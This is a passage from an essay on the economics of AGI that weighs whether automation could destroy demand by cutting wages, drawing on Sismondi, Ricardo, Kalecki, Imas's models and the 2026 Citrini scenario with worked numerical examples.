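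This works when people value something that the human does better, but not when they value the fact that a human did it. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and programs have since become far stronger than any person, but people still follow human tournaments. More computing power improves a program's chess but doesn't make it human. For goods like this, no amount of computing can replace a person, so Restrepo's assumption that a finite amount is always enough fails. If buyers kept spending 10% of their incomes on such work however rich they became, and the money went to the people who did it, the labour share could not fall below 10%.

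Marginal utility explains the premium for human work as it explains any other price. Suppose a buyer would pay up to £30 for a cup made by a potter and £10 for an identical machine-made one, which sells for £2. Buying the machine-made cup would leave her £8 better off, so she will pay the potter no more than £22. If clay and firing cost £2 and the potter makes one cup an hour, the potter can earn up to £20 an hour. As more people take up pottery, they have to sell to buyers who care less whether a cup is handmade, and the price falls.

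Marx's theory does not by itself imply this premium. Unless handmade cups count as a separate good, a potter who spends an hour on a cup that machines normally make in a minute creates only a minute's worth of value, just as the hand-loom weavers' hour came to count as half an hour. In the marginal account, the potter's work raises the price only because buyers care who made the cup, and only if they can tell. If machine-made cups could pass as handmade, the owners of the machines would collect the premium too.

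### Judging output by human flourishing

The price of a good doesn't show whether it improves anyone's life, and Ruan proposes a different measure for an economy with AGI. Under Flourishing Value Theory, the value of a technology or institution is the lasting difference it makes to people's ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. The assessment accounts for who gains and who loses. It also sets minimum standards, including for health and freedom from manipulation, and gains elsewhere can't compensate for falling below them.

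Ruan illustrates the theory with two imaginary firms that use identical AI agents to halve the human hours needed per unit of output, and both raise their profits. One dismisses staff quickly and passes the gains mainly to shareholders, while the other phases in the change, shares profits with workers and shortens their hours. The firms score about equally on the usual measures of productivity and profit, but the second scores higher on Ruan's measure.

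But customers would have no reason to pay the two firms different prices for the same service. Flourishing Value Theory is a standard for judging what an economy produces. It contains no equation for prices and does not predict whether output will sell. Ruan likewise distinguishes describing how markets assign prices from asking whether the results are worth having. In the theory, price is still a sign of what remains scarce and who has market power.

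Jevons deliberately avoided such judgements. He counted anything a person desires and works for as useful to that person, and said that economics treats people "not as they ought to be, but as they are". Ruan argues for giving up this neutrality because AI systems can shape the wants they satisfy, which makes a purchase weaker evidence that the buyer benefits. This is a serious objection to measuring welfare by sales, but under the alternative someone must decide how much health counts against income or free time. Ruan leaves those weights to democratic and professional procedures, which could reach different answers in different places.

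Unlike the market price, the standard includes the needs of the woman with no income, so an economy that supplied her would rank above one that did not. At £2 a unit, though, somebody still has to pay £6 for her three units.

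## The case that automation destroys its own customers

Someone with no income cannot buy a good that costs £2, and automation could put many more people in that position. An employer counts a wage as a cost, but it is also revenue for the firms where the worker spends it. A supermarket that replaces its cashiers with machines saves all their pay and loses only what they used to spend in its own shops. If every employer does the same, the supermarket also loses the spending of other employers' former staff.

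The money employers save on wages goes to their owners, to the makers of the machines or, through lower prices, to customers. The argument is that these people spend less of it than the workers would have. Suppose firms cut their wage bill by £100 million and keep the saving as profit. If workers spent 90% of their pay and owners spend 20% of any extra profit, shops lose £90 million of sales to workers and gain £20 million of sales to owners. The shops then need fewer staff and fewer new machines, so spending falls again.

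Partial automation is enough to cause a shortfall in demand. Each time a machine replaces a worker, income moves from someone who spends most of it to someone who spends little of it. The machines can make more than before and the goods are just as useful, but firms can't find enough buyers at a price that covers their costs.

### Sismondi, Malthus, Marx and Ford

In 1819, when English merchants were struggling to sell their stock, the Swiss economist Jean Charles Léonard de Sismondi published a version of the argument that automation destroys its own customers. The Marxist Rosa Luxemburg quotes him at length in a study that Wikirouge's *II. Historical Exposition of the Problem* reproduces. She reports that the merchants took losses of 25 to 33⅓% in Italy, Germany, Russia and Brazil, while framework knitters in Nottingham earned four to seven shillings a week for working 14 to 16 hours a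 day.

Sismondi accused Ricardo and the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say of assuming that people would buy whatever firms produced, when they can buy only what their income allows. He thought machines were a blessing in themselves, but in England he saw power looms and steam engines taking away workers' livelihoods while London's shops displayed "goods sufficient for the consumption of the world". The unsold stock is weak evidence for his theory, because the Napoleonic Wars had just ended. Luxemburg points out that Napoleon's blockade had led European countries to build up their own industries, and that years of war had left them with less to spend on English goods.

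Thomas Malthus argued in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1820) that workers as a group can never buy everything they make, because nobody hires a worker unless the product will sell for more than the wage. Somebody else has to buy the rest. Malthus thought that employers preferred to save, so he relied on landowners, their servants and other people who consume goods without making any.

Marx distinguished producing surplus value from **realising** it, which means turning it into money by selling the product. In his example, a spinner adds 3 shillings of surplus value in a twelve-hour day, but the manufacturer doesn't have those 3 shillings until somebody pays 30 shillings for the yarn. In *Capital Vol. III* Marx argued that low wages and the capitalists' own drive to save and expand restrict what society can buy. But he did not think crises happen because workers have too little to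 spend, and he observed in the second volume that wages generally rise just before a crisis.

Martin Ford, an American software entrepreneur, applied the argument to computers and robots in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). He compares the mass market to a tunnel full of lights. Each light is a person, and its brightness shows how much that person can spend. As machines take over jobs, the lights dim and the businesses that sell to these people lose sales. Ford concluded that "an economy driven by mass-market production must ultimately go into decline", a passage quoted by the economist Alex Imas in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* Ford made a similar case in *Rise of the Robots* (2015). Weavers who lost their work to power looms could eventually move to other trades, but Ford expected machines to take the new jobs as well.

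Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, writes in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (2026) that people who work in AI have no answer when he asks them who will buy their products. Some executives predict a three- or four-day week. Reich replies that employers will pay only three or four days' wages, leaving workers with less to spend.

### Citrini's "ghost GDP"

In February 2026 the argument reached the stock market through Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a memo written as if in June 2028, looking back on a slump. James van Geelen, who runs the investment research firm Citrini, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. Diane Brady (2026) described its subject as AI that is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand".

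In the story, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak. Labour's share of GDP has dropped from 56% in 2024 to 46%. Commentators talk about "ghost GDP", production that counts towards GDP but generates money that never reaches ordinary consumers. Companies lay off staff and spend part of the saving on AI. The former staff then spend less, and companies whose sales suffer buy more AI to protect their margins. The story describes this as a loop with "no natural brake".

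Their example is a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Of the $30 million the staff have lost, half goes to AI suppliers and the company keeps the rest. If workers spend 90% of their income and the people who receive the money instead spend 20% of it, consumer spending falls by $21 million. The company's AI budget has quadrupled but its total costs have fallen, so a drop in sales gives it a reason to buy more AI rather than less.

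The phrase "ghost GDP" is misleading, because statisticians record market output at the price it sells for, so somebody must have bought it. In the story, some of the buying is investment by the largest cloud companies, which are spending $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres. But the wages that such sales used to generate have disappeared, and later in the story GDP falls too.

The authors expect severe damage because the people who lose their jobs are well paid. They say the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, and they suppose that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. But if high earners spend this much, rich people have evidently not run out of things to buy, which makes it harder to believe that the owners of AI companies would leave their profits unspent.

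The essay is an investor's scenario rather than a research finding. Its headlines from 2027 and 2028 are invented, it contains no economic model, and the authors call it "a scenario, not a prediction". Citrini sells research on shares and, according to *State of the Themes* (Citrini, 2026), publishes a model portfolio.

On Monday 23 February, the day after publication, an exchange-traded fund of software companies lost 4.8%, as The Edge Singapore reported, and the S&P 500 fell 1%. DoorDash and American Express, which the scenario names as casualties, each lost more than 6.5%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. There were other causes. Anthropic announced a tool for the old programming language COBOL on the same day, and IBM, whose mainframes run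 COBOL, fell 13.2%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Investors were also worried about tariffs.

Share prices are poor evidence for the argument about demand. In Citrini's scenario, AI makes it easy to start rival delivery apps, which pass more of the fee to drivers. That hurts DoorDash's shareholders without reducing what drivers and customers can spend. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman could not think of a case in which new technology had caused a recession by wiping out an industry. He allowed that this could happen if the losers had large debts and had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. Citrini's scenario includes this, since its laid-off professionals have mortgages, but Krugman saw no evidence of it.

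Some commentators called the scenario pure Marx, but Roberts, the Marxist critic of Dmitriev, disagreed. In his reading of Marx, the slump runs in the opposite order. Profitability falls first, then capitalists stop investing and dismiss workers, and consumption falls last. The fall in profitability would be the brake that Citrini says is missing.

### An island with ten owners

Citrini describes the spiral without showing when it would happen. Imas, who teaches at the University of Chicago and works on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, built a model to find out. He begins with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The workers use the owners' nets and ladders to gather the food, and they spend all their wages on it. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more.

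Somebody then invents nets that fish by themselves. The workers move to the coconut groves, fish becomes cheap, and total output rises, as it usually has when machines took over one kind of work. Then somebody invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The owners still want 20 items each, so total sales are 200 a day, although the machines could make 10,000. Nobody has a reason to run them at full speed or build more.

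In this story, hungry people sit beside idle machines. The parable works only if the owners control the nets, the ladders and the groves, or if the workers have no other way to get at the food. Otherwise they could fish with their own hands and trade with each other. Competition also wouldn't bring the price down to zero because, as Imas notes, producers still have to pay for energy, land and materials.

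His formula replaces the island with a whole economy in which firms make only what people buy. Part of what people buy is **baseline consumption**, which they buy whatever their income. The rest depends on the average propensity to consume, which weights the marginal propensities of workers and owners by their shares of income. Since output equals consumption:

Output = baseline consumption / (1 − average propensity to consume)

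Imas supposes that workers spend 90% of an extra pound and owners 20%. AGI then cuts the labour share from 60% to 5% and lowers prices by 30%:

| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average propensity to consume | 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.62 | 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 38 / 0.38 = 100 | 40 / 0.765 ≈ 52 |

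The division gives the sum of successive rounds of spending. Before AGI, the 38 that people spend regardless of their income becomes other people's income, and they spend 62% of it, or 23.6. The people who receive that spend 14.6, and so on until the total reaches 100. After AGI, the first round is slightly larger, at 40, but the next is only 9.4 and the one after that 2.2. Output falls by almost half, although the economy could make far more than before.

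*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) applies the same difference in spending habits to a model of competing firms in a single industry. In the model, demand for the industry's goods falls in a straight line as the average rate of automation rises.

Imas writes that the labour share would have to fall a long way before output shrank, depending on how strongly people respond to lower prices. The formula shows how much depends on that response. This table uses his propensities and starting output:

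| Baseline consumption after AGI | Output shrinks if the labour share falls below |
|---|---|
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 70 | 14% |
| 80 | 0% |

If baseline consumption rises only to 40, as in Imas's example, output starts to shrink once the labour share has fallen by three points. At Citrini's labour share of 46%, output would be 84. If baseline consumption slightly more than doubles, output grows even when labour receives nothing. In a model from Anthropic, AI also displaces workers, but it raises productivity and the demand for capital and speeds up the discovery of new ideas. In Imas's formula, these gains raise output only if they lead people to spend more.

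The model also doesn't specify who does the spending. After AGI, workers earn 5% of 52, or about 2.6, and owners earn nearly 50. Because consumption equals output, households together spend everything they earn. Either the owners spend almost 50, more than the 40 they earned before AGI, or the workers spend more than they earn, using savings, loans or public payments. In the first case, the owners can hardly have run out of things they want to buy. In the second, the slump gets worse when the savings run out, unless public payments continue.

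### Satiation and artificial light

Baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40 in the example, despite the fall in prices, because Imas assumes **satiation**. People eventually have enough food, cars and toasters, and they don't buy more when prices fall further. His example is artificial light, which he takes from the economist Luis Garicano. A worker in 1800 had to give up a day's pay to light a home. Light was about 40,000 times cheaper in real terms by the 1990s, but people didn't use 40,000 times as much, because once a room is bright enough, extra light is worth very little. As a result, lighting became a tiny part of the economy.

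A reader of the essay replied that each person now uses about 13,000 times as much light as in 1800. On that figure, spending on light per head would still be about a third of its 1800 level. But people kept using more light after the first few-hundredfold increase, because they found uses for it that nobody had in 1800.

Satiation with one good is also much easier to show than satiation with everything. People who spent less on light spent more on other things. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, imagines a Mongolian of the distant past trying to predict the effects of automation in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The Mongolian might have expected people to get their fill of horses, yogurt and yurts and then spend all their money on singers. Instead people invented new things to buy, and the share of spending that goes to singers has stayed negligible.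 Imas himself lists air conditioning, foreign travel, cosmetic surgery and video games as goods that earlier generations never imagined wanting. He thinks AGI could add others, such as life-extending treatments, which rich owners might pay a great deal for.

### When savings find no borrower

The simple version of the model leaves out investment, so money that owners don't spend drops out of the model. In reality they would deposit it, lend it or buy shares with it, and firms could use it to build machines. Imas's second version adds investment. Before AGI, output is again 100, but 15 of it is now new equipment bought by firms. His figures fit a baseline consumption of 23, because 23 + 62 + 15 = 100.

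After AGI, if output were still 100, people would consume only 23 + 23.5 = 46.5. Firms would have to buy the other 53.5 as equipment, three and a half times as much as before, even though they would be selling little more than half as much to consumers. Lower interest rates would encourage them to borrow and build. The **natural rate of interest** is the rate at which investment would absorb everything people want to save, with the economy at full capacity. If owners save enough, this rate can be well below zero, but banks and central banks can't push actual rates that low because savers can hold cash instead.

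Since the interest rate cannot fall far enough, output falls instead. If firms keep investing 15% of output, the economy settles where:

Output = 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) = 23 / 0.615 ≈ 37

At that level people consume about 32 and firms invest between 5 and 6, which equals what people save. The owners still want to save most of their income, but they have much less of it. The stock of machines also shrinks by nearly two-thirds, since firms don't replace equipment they cannot use. Cutting interest rates does not solve the problem here, because firms are held back by a lack of customers, not by the cost of loans.

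Demand takes time to fall, and a period of heavy investment may come first. While firms are building data centres and robots, their orders support demand and can hide the drop in workers' spending. The shortage of demand appears when the building slows down.

### What the collapse needs

Imas had noticed that the papers behind forecasts of AI-driven growth did not discuss a collapse in demand. Several of them use Charles Hulten's theorem, under which the economy gains from a cheaper input in proportion to that input's share of total costs. If the labour in some sector accounts for 10% of GDP, making that labour free raises GDP by 10%. This assumes that the economy sells everything it can produce. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) makes the same assumption explicitly. In its model, output always equals the economy's potential, which the paper acknowledges in its appendix rules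 out a recession caused by job losses. Models that assume sufficient demand cannot be evidence that demand will hold up.

Imas nevertheless concluded that AGI would probably not shrink the economy. The collapse he describes would require nearly all labour income to disappear too quickly for people to find other work. The owners would also have to be satiated, their savings would have to not turn into investment, and governments would have to do nothing while output fell. He thinks any one of these is conceivable, but finds it hard to believe that they would all happen together.

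In the interview with Patel, he added that the limit on what owners want has to be absolute, and that it is not enough for them to value each extra purchase a little less. Patel objected that in a world with AGI, people would surely want to invest in more data centres to run it. Trammell had told Imas that his conditions were very implausible, and Imas answered that this was the point of the essay.

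The trading firm Citadel Securities made a similar list of conditions in its reply to Citrini, which Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026) quotes. The list includes near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response and hardly any investment to absorb the savings. It adds that firms must adopt AI much faster than they do now and that computing power must expand without limit. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, explains the last condition. If every firm automated at once, computing power would become more expensive, and firms would keep workers wherever it cost more than they did. This would slow Citrini's spiral, though only slightly if computing power keeps getting cheaper.

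Imas's list shows that a collapse is unlikely, but a slowdown requires much less. Growth slows without turning negative if owners spend somewhat less than workers and investment fills only part of the gap. Imas expects this effect to keep AI-driven growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI* reports that he takes seriously the possibility of high unemployment and the drag it would put on the economy. He also stresses that GDP is a poor measure of the harm, because an economy can grow while a large part of its population loses its main source of income.

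Output could also fall without satiation. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) describes an economy in which one firm is the only seller and the only employer. Once AI is productive enough, the firm replaces its workers and then earns more profit by producing less. In a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, automation cuts young people's wages, which reduces the savings that pay for new machines.

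### Milanovic on profit without wages

Milanovic, who applied Marx's prices of production to AI, takes the same worry further. He argues that full automation would bring the rate of profit to zero in neoclassical economics, the mainstream approach that builds on marginal utility, as well as in Marx's theory. If production employs nobody, total wages are close to zero and it is unclear who could buy the output, so demand is too low and the rate of profit falls to zero or nearly so. He thinks a large labour-intensive sector alongside the automated one, or massive redistribution to people who don't work, could prevent this.

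Profit doesn't have to disappear when wages do, even in Imas's collapse. In his first example total output falls from 100 to 52, but the owners' share rises from 40% to 95%, so their income rises from 40 to almost 50. With a labour share of zero, output would be 40 / 0.8 = 50, all of it profit. In the version with investment, the owners' income falls, but only from 40 to about 35.

These profits exist because people who don't earn wages still buy things. In Steedman's economy without workers, the three owners' profits were likewise exactly enough to buy the consumption good that was left over. For Milanovic's result to hold, the owners would have to consume and invest almost nothing, and nobody else could have savings or public payments to spend. The rate of profit could still fall sharply if firms had built far more machines than they could use, because the same profit would be spread over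 more capital.

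## The case that automated output will still find buyers

The argument against the fear that automation will destroy its own customers is that production always generates enough income to buy the product, even when firms pay less in wages. When a phone sells for £400, the whole £400 becomes somebody's income, whether as wages, as profit, or as payments to suppliers who divide up their own sales in the same way. Replacing a factory's workers with machines changes who receives that income, but not the total.

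### Say's law and its weak point

Economists call this argument Say's law, after the French economist whom Sismondi attacked for it. They usually sum it up as "supply creates its own demand", and in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* the American economist Larry Kotlikoff traces it to Say's treatise of 1803. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (Ishii, 2018) reports that the historian of economics Mark Blaug thought Keynes had invented the phrase and Say had claimed only that people buy goods with other goods.

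In Kotlikoff's example, Joe makes shoes and Sally makes pizza. If they swap, each supplies as much value as the other. If they don't, Joe keeps his shoes and Sally her pizza, so in a sense each has demanded what they made. In this form, Say's law is true by definition. It is informative about markets only because making something others want gives them a reason to make something in return. Kotlikoff adds that if Joe and Sally each doubt the other will buy, both may give up their trades and pick wild berries.

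Say applied the idea to rising productivity in his *Letters to Malthus on Political Economy and Stagnation of Commerce*. He imagined that French farms doubled their output with no more farmers. France could then have 45 million people working in other occupations. Manufacturers would sell more to the countryside than before and sell the rest to each other.

The Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch extended the argument to machines in 1821. Suppose an invention cuts the price of cotton cloth by nine-tenths, because a tenth of the workers and capital can now make the same amount. McCulloch expected people to buy much more cloth at that price. Even if they didn't, they would have money left over for other things, and the firms making those things would hire the displaced workers. If spending on cloth fell from £100 million to £10 million, the people who made the cloth would lose £90 million of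 income, but customers would have that £90 million to spend elsewhere.

McCulloch thought that people's wants were unlimited, apart from food and a few other goods. He also assumed that the money saved on cloth "would not be permitted to lie idle". Joe and Sally barter, so neither can sell without buying, but once people use money, Joe can sell his shoes and keep the cash. If the customers for cloth save half of their £90 million, and banks lend it to a firm that builds a mill, the builders receive the money and total spending does not change. If no firm wants to borrow it, sales across the economy fall by £45 million, and the sellers then cut their own spending. Say's law therefore holds only if somebody invests whatever other people save, and in Imas's model of a collapse nobody does.

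McCulloch's argument also depends on the price falling. If the cloth makers keep the old price, the £90 million goes to them as profit, and total spending depends on what they do with it.

### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo had agreed with McCulloch for most of his career. In March 1820 he reassured McCulloch by letter that machines would not reduce the demand for labour, because if they pushed wages down, other employers would find workers cheaper than machines. A year later he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles*, in which he said he had supported "doctrines which I now think erroneous" and argued that machines could do lasting harm to workers.

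The economist Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), restated Ricardo's numerical example with round numbers of men. A capitalist starts each year with enough food and other necessaries to employ 26 men. Twenty of them produce the necessaries for the following year, and six make goods for the capitalist himself. One year he has ten men build a machine instead. With the machine, seven men can produce the necessaries for 13:

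| | Before | Year of building | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men producing necessaries | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Men building the machine | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Men making goods for the capitalist | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Men employed** | **26** | **26** | **13** |
| Necessaries produced, enough for | 26 men | 13 men | 13 men |

Half of the men have lost their jobs, but the capitalist lives as well as before, so he has no reason to regret the machine. He also has no trouble selling his output, because he produces necessaries for only 13 men, and the 13 men he employs consume them. Both total output and demand have fallen.

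McCulloch protested in June 1821 that Ricardo had damaged public confidence in political economy by siding with Malthus and Sismondi. Ricardo replied that Malthus thought output would outgrow demand, whereas he himself thought machines could reduce both. McCulloch apologised for the mistake, but still argued that output could not fall without raising the price of cotton goods.

Ricardo answered him at the end of the month, in a letter printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*. He accepted that the price might rise a little until new capital entered the trade. But the cotton workers had spent their wages on corn and cloth, he argued, and the sellers of corn and cloth had bought cotton goods in return, so all three trades would sell less once the workers lost their wages. If machines could do all the work, he wrote, there would be no demand for labour, and "Nobody would be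 entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist".

McCulloch made his best objection in his own textbook, where he argued that nobody would tie up a fortune in a machine, and risk a change of fashion, just to earn the profit he already had. Firms buy machines to make the usual quantity more cheaply, and competition then lowers prices and increases output. This is a good reason to think that Ricardo's example is unusual, and Ricardo accepted that every class could gain if the machine raised output enough. But his remark about machines that do all the work does not depend on output falling, because only people with property could buy what the machines made, however much it was.

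### Kalecki's equation

If only capitalists can buy, it matters whether they can earn a profit by selling to each other. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki answered this in the 1930s with a short piece of accounting. Take an economy with no government or foreign trade, where workers spend all their wages. Everything that firms earn goes to wages or profits, and everything they sell goes to workers, to capitalists, or to firms buying new equipment:

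Wages + profits = workers' consumption + capitalists' consumption + investment

Workers' consumption equals wages, so the two cancel:

**Profits = investment + capitalists' consumption**

Kalecki argued that capitalists' spending determines their profits, because they can decide how much to spend but not how much to earn. When one of them buys a yacht or a machine, the money becomes income for the firms and workers that make it. The workers spend their wages on other firms' goods, so capitalists as a group get back everything they spent.

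Malthus had relied on landlords and their servants to buy what workers could not. In Kalecki's equation, the capitalists buy it themselves. The table shows what happens if firms cut wages and capitalists keep spending 40:

| | Wages of 60 | Wages of 30 | No wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Capitalists' consumption | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Investment | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total sales** | **100** | **70** | **40** |
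| Wages | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| **Profits** | **40** | **40** | **40** |

Each firm saves money by cutting wages, but firms as a whole lose the same amount in sales, so total profit stays at 40. Firms can still profit when they pay no wages, as in Steedman's economy, where the owners buy the whole product.

The equation does not show that firms can sell everything they are able to make. With no wages, they sell only 40, though they have the equipment to make 100. For firms to sell 100, capitalists would have to want to consume and invest 100 between them. They don't need to have earned the money first, because banks can lend it to them, and their spending then comes back to them as profit.

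Government borrowing also adds to profits, and saving by workers reduces them. Even in the last column, where nobody has a job, profits rise from 40 to 60 if the government borrows 20 to pay pensions and the pensioners spend it all.

### Turning a slump into a boom

Central banks can encourage owners to spend by lowering interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, built a model to test whether that would be enough. Nine-tenths of the model's population are workers, who spend everything they earn. The other tenth are capitalists, who value wealth for its own sake, so they save a larger share of each extra pound as they get richer. In the model, an advance in AI increases the range of tasks machines can do.

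In their numerical example, capital's share of income rises from 40% to 43% over a few years. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, capitalists still spend 40 in total, as in Kalecki's table, so their income stays at 40. But 40 is now 43% of output, so output must fall from 100 to 40 / 0.43, or about 93, and workers bear the whole loss.

If the central bank instead keeps everybody in work, output eventually rises by 10%. The incomes below follow from the paper's shares:

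| | Before AI | Interest rate unchanged | Full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93.0 | 110 |
| Capitalists' income | 40 | 40 | 47.3 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53.0 | 62.7 |

The boom starts with investment, as firms buy the machines the new technology needs. Workers consume less at first, because their share of income falls before the extra machines have raised output much. Later they consume more than they did before AI.

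Fornaro and Wolf name two difficulties with this policy, one of which is early inflation. Machines have taken over some of the workers' tasks, so firms will employ everybody only if labour becomes cheaper relative to goods. Employers rarely cut money wages, so prices have to rise instead. A central bank that refuses to let prices rise has to accept higher unemployment. In the model, AI does reduce inflation by making firms more productive, as many people expect, but this effect is too weak at first to outweigh the fall in demand for labour. Inflation drops slightly below target only after firms have installed more machines.

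The other difficulty is that interest rates can fall only so far. The natural rate of interest rises at first, while firms are borrowing to invest. When the investment boom ends, the rate falls below its starting point, because workers receive a smaller share of income and spend less. In the paper's example, bonds pay 0.5% after inflation before AI arrives, so the central bank has little room to cut. Once the rate the central bank needs is below zero, output stays below what the economy could produce. Firms then invest less, which reduces what the economy can produce later.

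The paper describes its numbers as highly speculative and doesn't predict a slump. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up scientific discovery, which could encourage people to invest and spend more. But workers gain from the boom in its example only because the labour share falls so little. With output at 110, they earn more than before as long as their share stays above 54.5%. If it fell to 50%, they would earn 55, down from 60, even though the central bank had prevented a slump.

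### Automation that pays for itself

The other large purchase owners can make is more machines. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could fund its own expansion without savings from wages. They treat AI as **artificial labour**, which does tasks as workers do but which firms can build, own and multiply like machines. In their model, workers, owners of artificial labour and owners of ordinary capital each save a fixed share of their income.

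To keep going, automation needs enough investment to replace worn-out equipment and to extend machines to new tasks. Edhan and Hellman say that automation reaches **breakaway** when savings out of non-wage income are enough to pay for this. In the following example, with invented numbers, owners save 30% of their income and workers save 10%:

| | Before | After more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 98 |
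| Income of ordinary capital | 40 | 39.2 |
| Income of artificial labour | 30 | 41.2 |
| Wages | 30 | 17.6 |
| Owners' saving | 21.0 | 24.1 |
| Workers' saving | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Investment needed | 22 | 23 |

Before the latest automation, owners' savings are 1 short of what further automation requires, so it can continue only because workers save too. Afterwards, the owners can finance it alone. Output has fallen, as it can in the model if AI takes over tasks that people did better, but the owners' share has grown so much that they save more. Breakaway can therefore happen before every task is automated, and even if the latest automation lowers output.

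Wages can collapse after breakaway, but need not. Automation leaves fewer tasks for people, but AI can also make people more productive at the tasks they keep. Edhan and Hellman find that total wages disappear if the loss of tasks keeps exceeding the combined effect of these productivity gains and the growth of capital. Jobs disappear more slowly than tasks, because firms can remove the person from a job only when machines can do every essential task in it. Suppose a job has ten essential tasks, and machines can do 90% of all tasks, scattered at random among jobs. The chance that machines can do all ten is about 35%, so about 65% of such jobs still need a person. When machines can do 99% of tasks, only about 10% do.

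This model shows that automation need not run out of finance as wages fall. It doesn't show that firms can sell their output, because it assumes they always produce as much as their equipment and workers allow. In the second column of the table, people save 25.9 altogether, but automation needs only 23. If owners invest no more than that and nobody else borrows the remaining 2.9, firms can't sell everything they make. Savings beyond what automation needs make it financially independent, but they also cause the slump in Imas's model.

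### When there is too little saving

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2019) worry about the opposite problem in *Robots Are Us*. In their model, people work when young, live on their savings when old, and leave nothing to their children. They buy two goods, called corn and prayer. Machines and computer code produce corn, while only people can supply prayer. Programmers write the code, which is useless by the next generation until somebody finds a way to keep 70% of it working.

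The first programmers to benefit earn more, because they can sell code that will last. But as old code accumulates, firms need fewer new programmers. Many programmers move into prayer, which lowers its price. Lower wages leave young people with less to save, so there is less money for the machines that the next generation will use. They also spend part of their savings on the rights to old code, which leaves even less for machines.

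The authors ran the model with two different saving rates. Each period lasts about 30 years, and the figures show changes from the starting point:

| | Workers save 20% | Workers save 85% |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Interest rate in the long run | +110.2% | +78.0% |

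With the lower saving rate, the stock of machines has fallen by 65% after six periods, although there is over 50% more code to run on them. People who are young when the breakthrough happens gain the equivalent of 14.2% over their lifetimes, but people born much later are 16.5% worse off than they would have been without it.

Benzell and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which everybody is a programmer and producing corn requires machines and code in fixed proportions. Once there is more code than the machines can use, another line of code is worth nothing and wages fall to zero. Nobody can save, so the next generation has no machines and produces nothing. They call the general mechanism a "dynamic counterpoint to Say's Law", because producing more code today reduces the supply of machines later.

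This danger and the one that Fornaro and Wolf describe cannot both occur at the same time. In their model, owners save more than firms want to borrow, and the natural rate of interest falls. In *Robots Are Us*, people save less than firms could use, and the interest rate doubles. The results differ mainly because of who saves. The old people in *Robots Are Us* own the machines but sell them and spend the proceeds before they die. If rich owners save much of their profits, as they do in the models of Edhan and Hellman and of Fornaro and Wolf, falling wages need not lead to a shortage of machines.

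Fornaro and Wolf cite research showing that a description of saving like theirs fits the behaviour of the richest 1% of Americans well. Benzell and colleagues cite studies showing that families do not share resources across generations as freely as many models assume. Both findings could be true, since people can hold on to wealth without planning to leave it to their children. But if a small, rich group owns most of the machines, too much saving looks more likely than too little.

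Kotlikoff concludes that falling wages will limit what young people can save, leaving the economy with less capital and permanently lower output. He expects total collapse only in extreme cases. He says older owners will spend their wealth or, if they have too much to spend or fear that governments will confiscate it, move it abroad for their heirs. In his essay's subtitle he asks what happens when nobody can afford to buy what robots produce, but the demand that fails in his account is mainly young people's demand for capital to live on in old age, rather than shoppers' demand for goods.

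He also criticises a well-known model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo for assuming that only people can invent new kinds of work and that families pass on enough wealth for those who lose their jobs to keep buying. Kotlikoff says journals have repeatedly rejected *Robots Are Us* as too speculative.

### An economy that serves only its owners

Suppose ten people out of a thousand own all the machines, and the machines do all the work. Output rises from 100 to 300. The owners consume 120 and spend the other 180 on new machines and power stations. By Kalecki's equation, their profits equal this spending, 300. Firms have sold everything, no machine stands idle, and average income has tripled. The other 990 people have no wages, so they can buy nothing unless they have savings or property or somebody gives them money.

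This could happen even if the owners were not cruel, because a firm that could make either bread or parts for data centres would earn nothing by making bread for people who cannot pay. The 990 could not count on feeding themselves either, since the owners could outbid them for farmland.

Ricardo wrote that if a country's profits and rents stayed the same, it did not matter whether it had ten or twelve million inhabitants. Sismondi replied that the only thing left to wish for would then be a king alone on the island, turning a crank while automata produced everything that England made. The king would not need customers, because he would consume the whole output himself.

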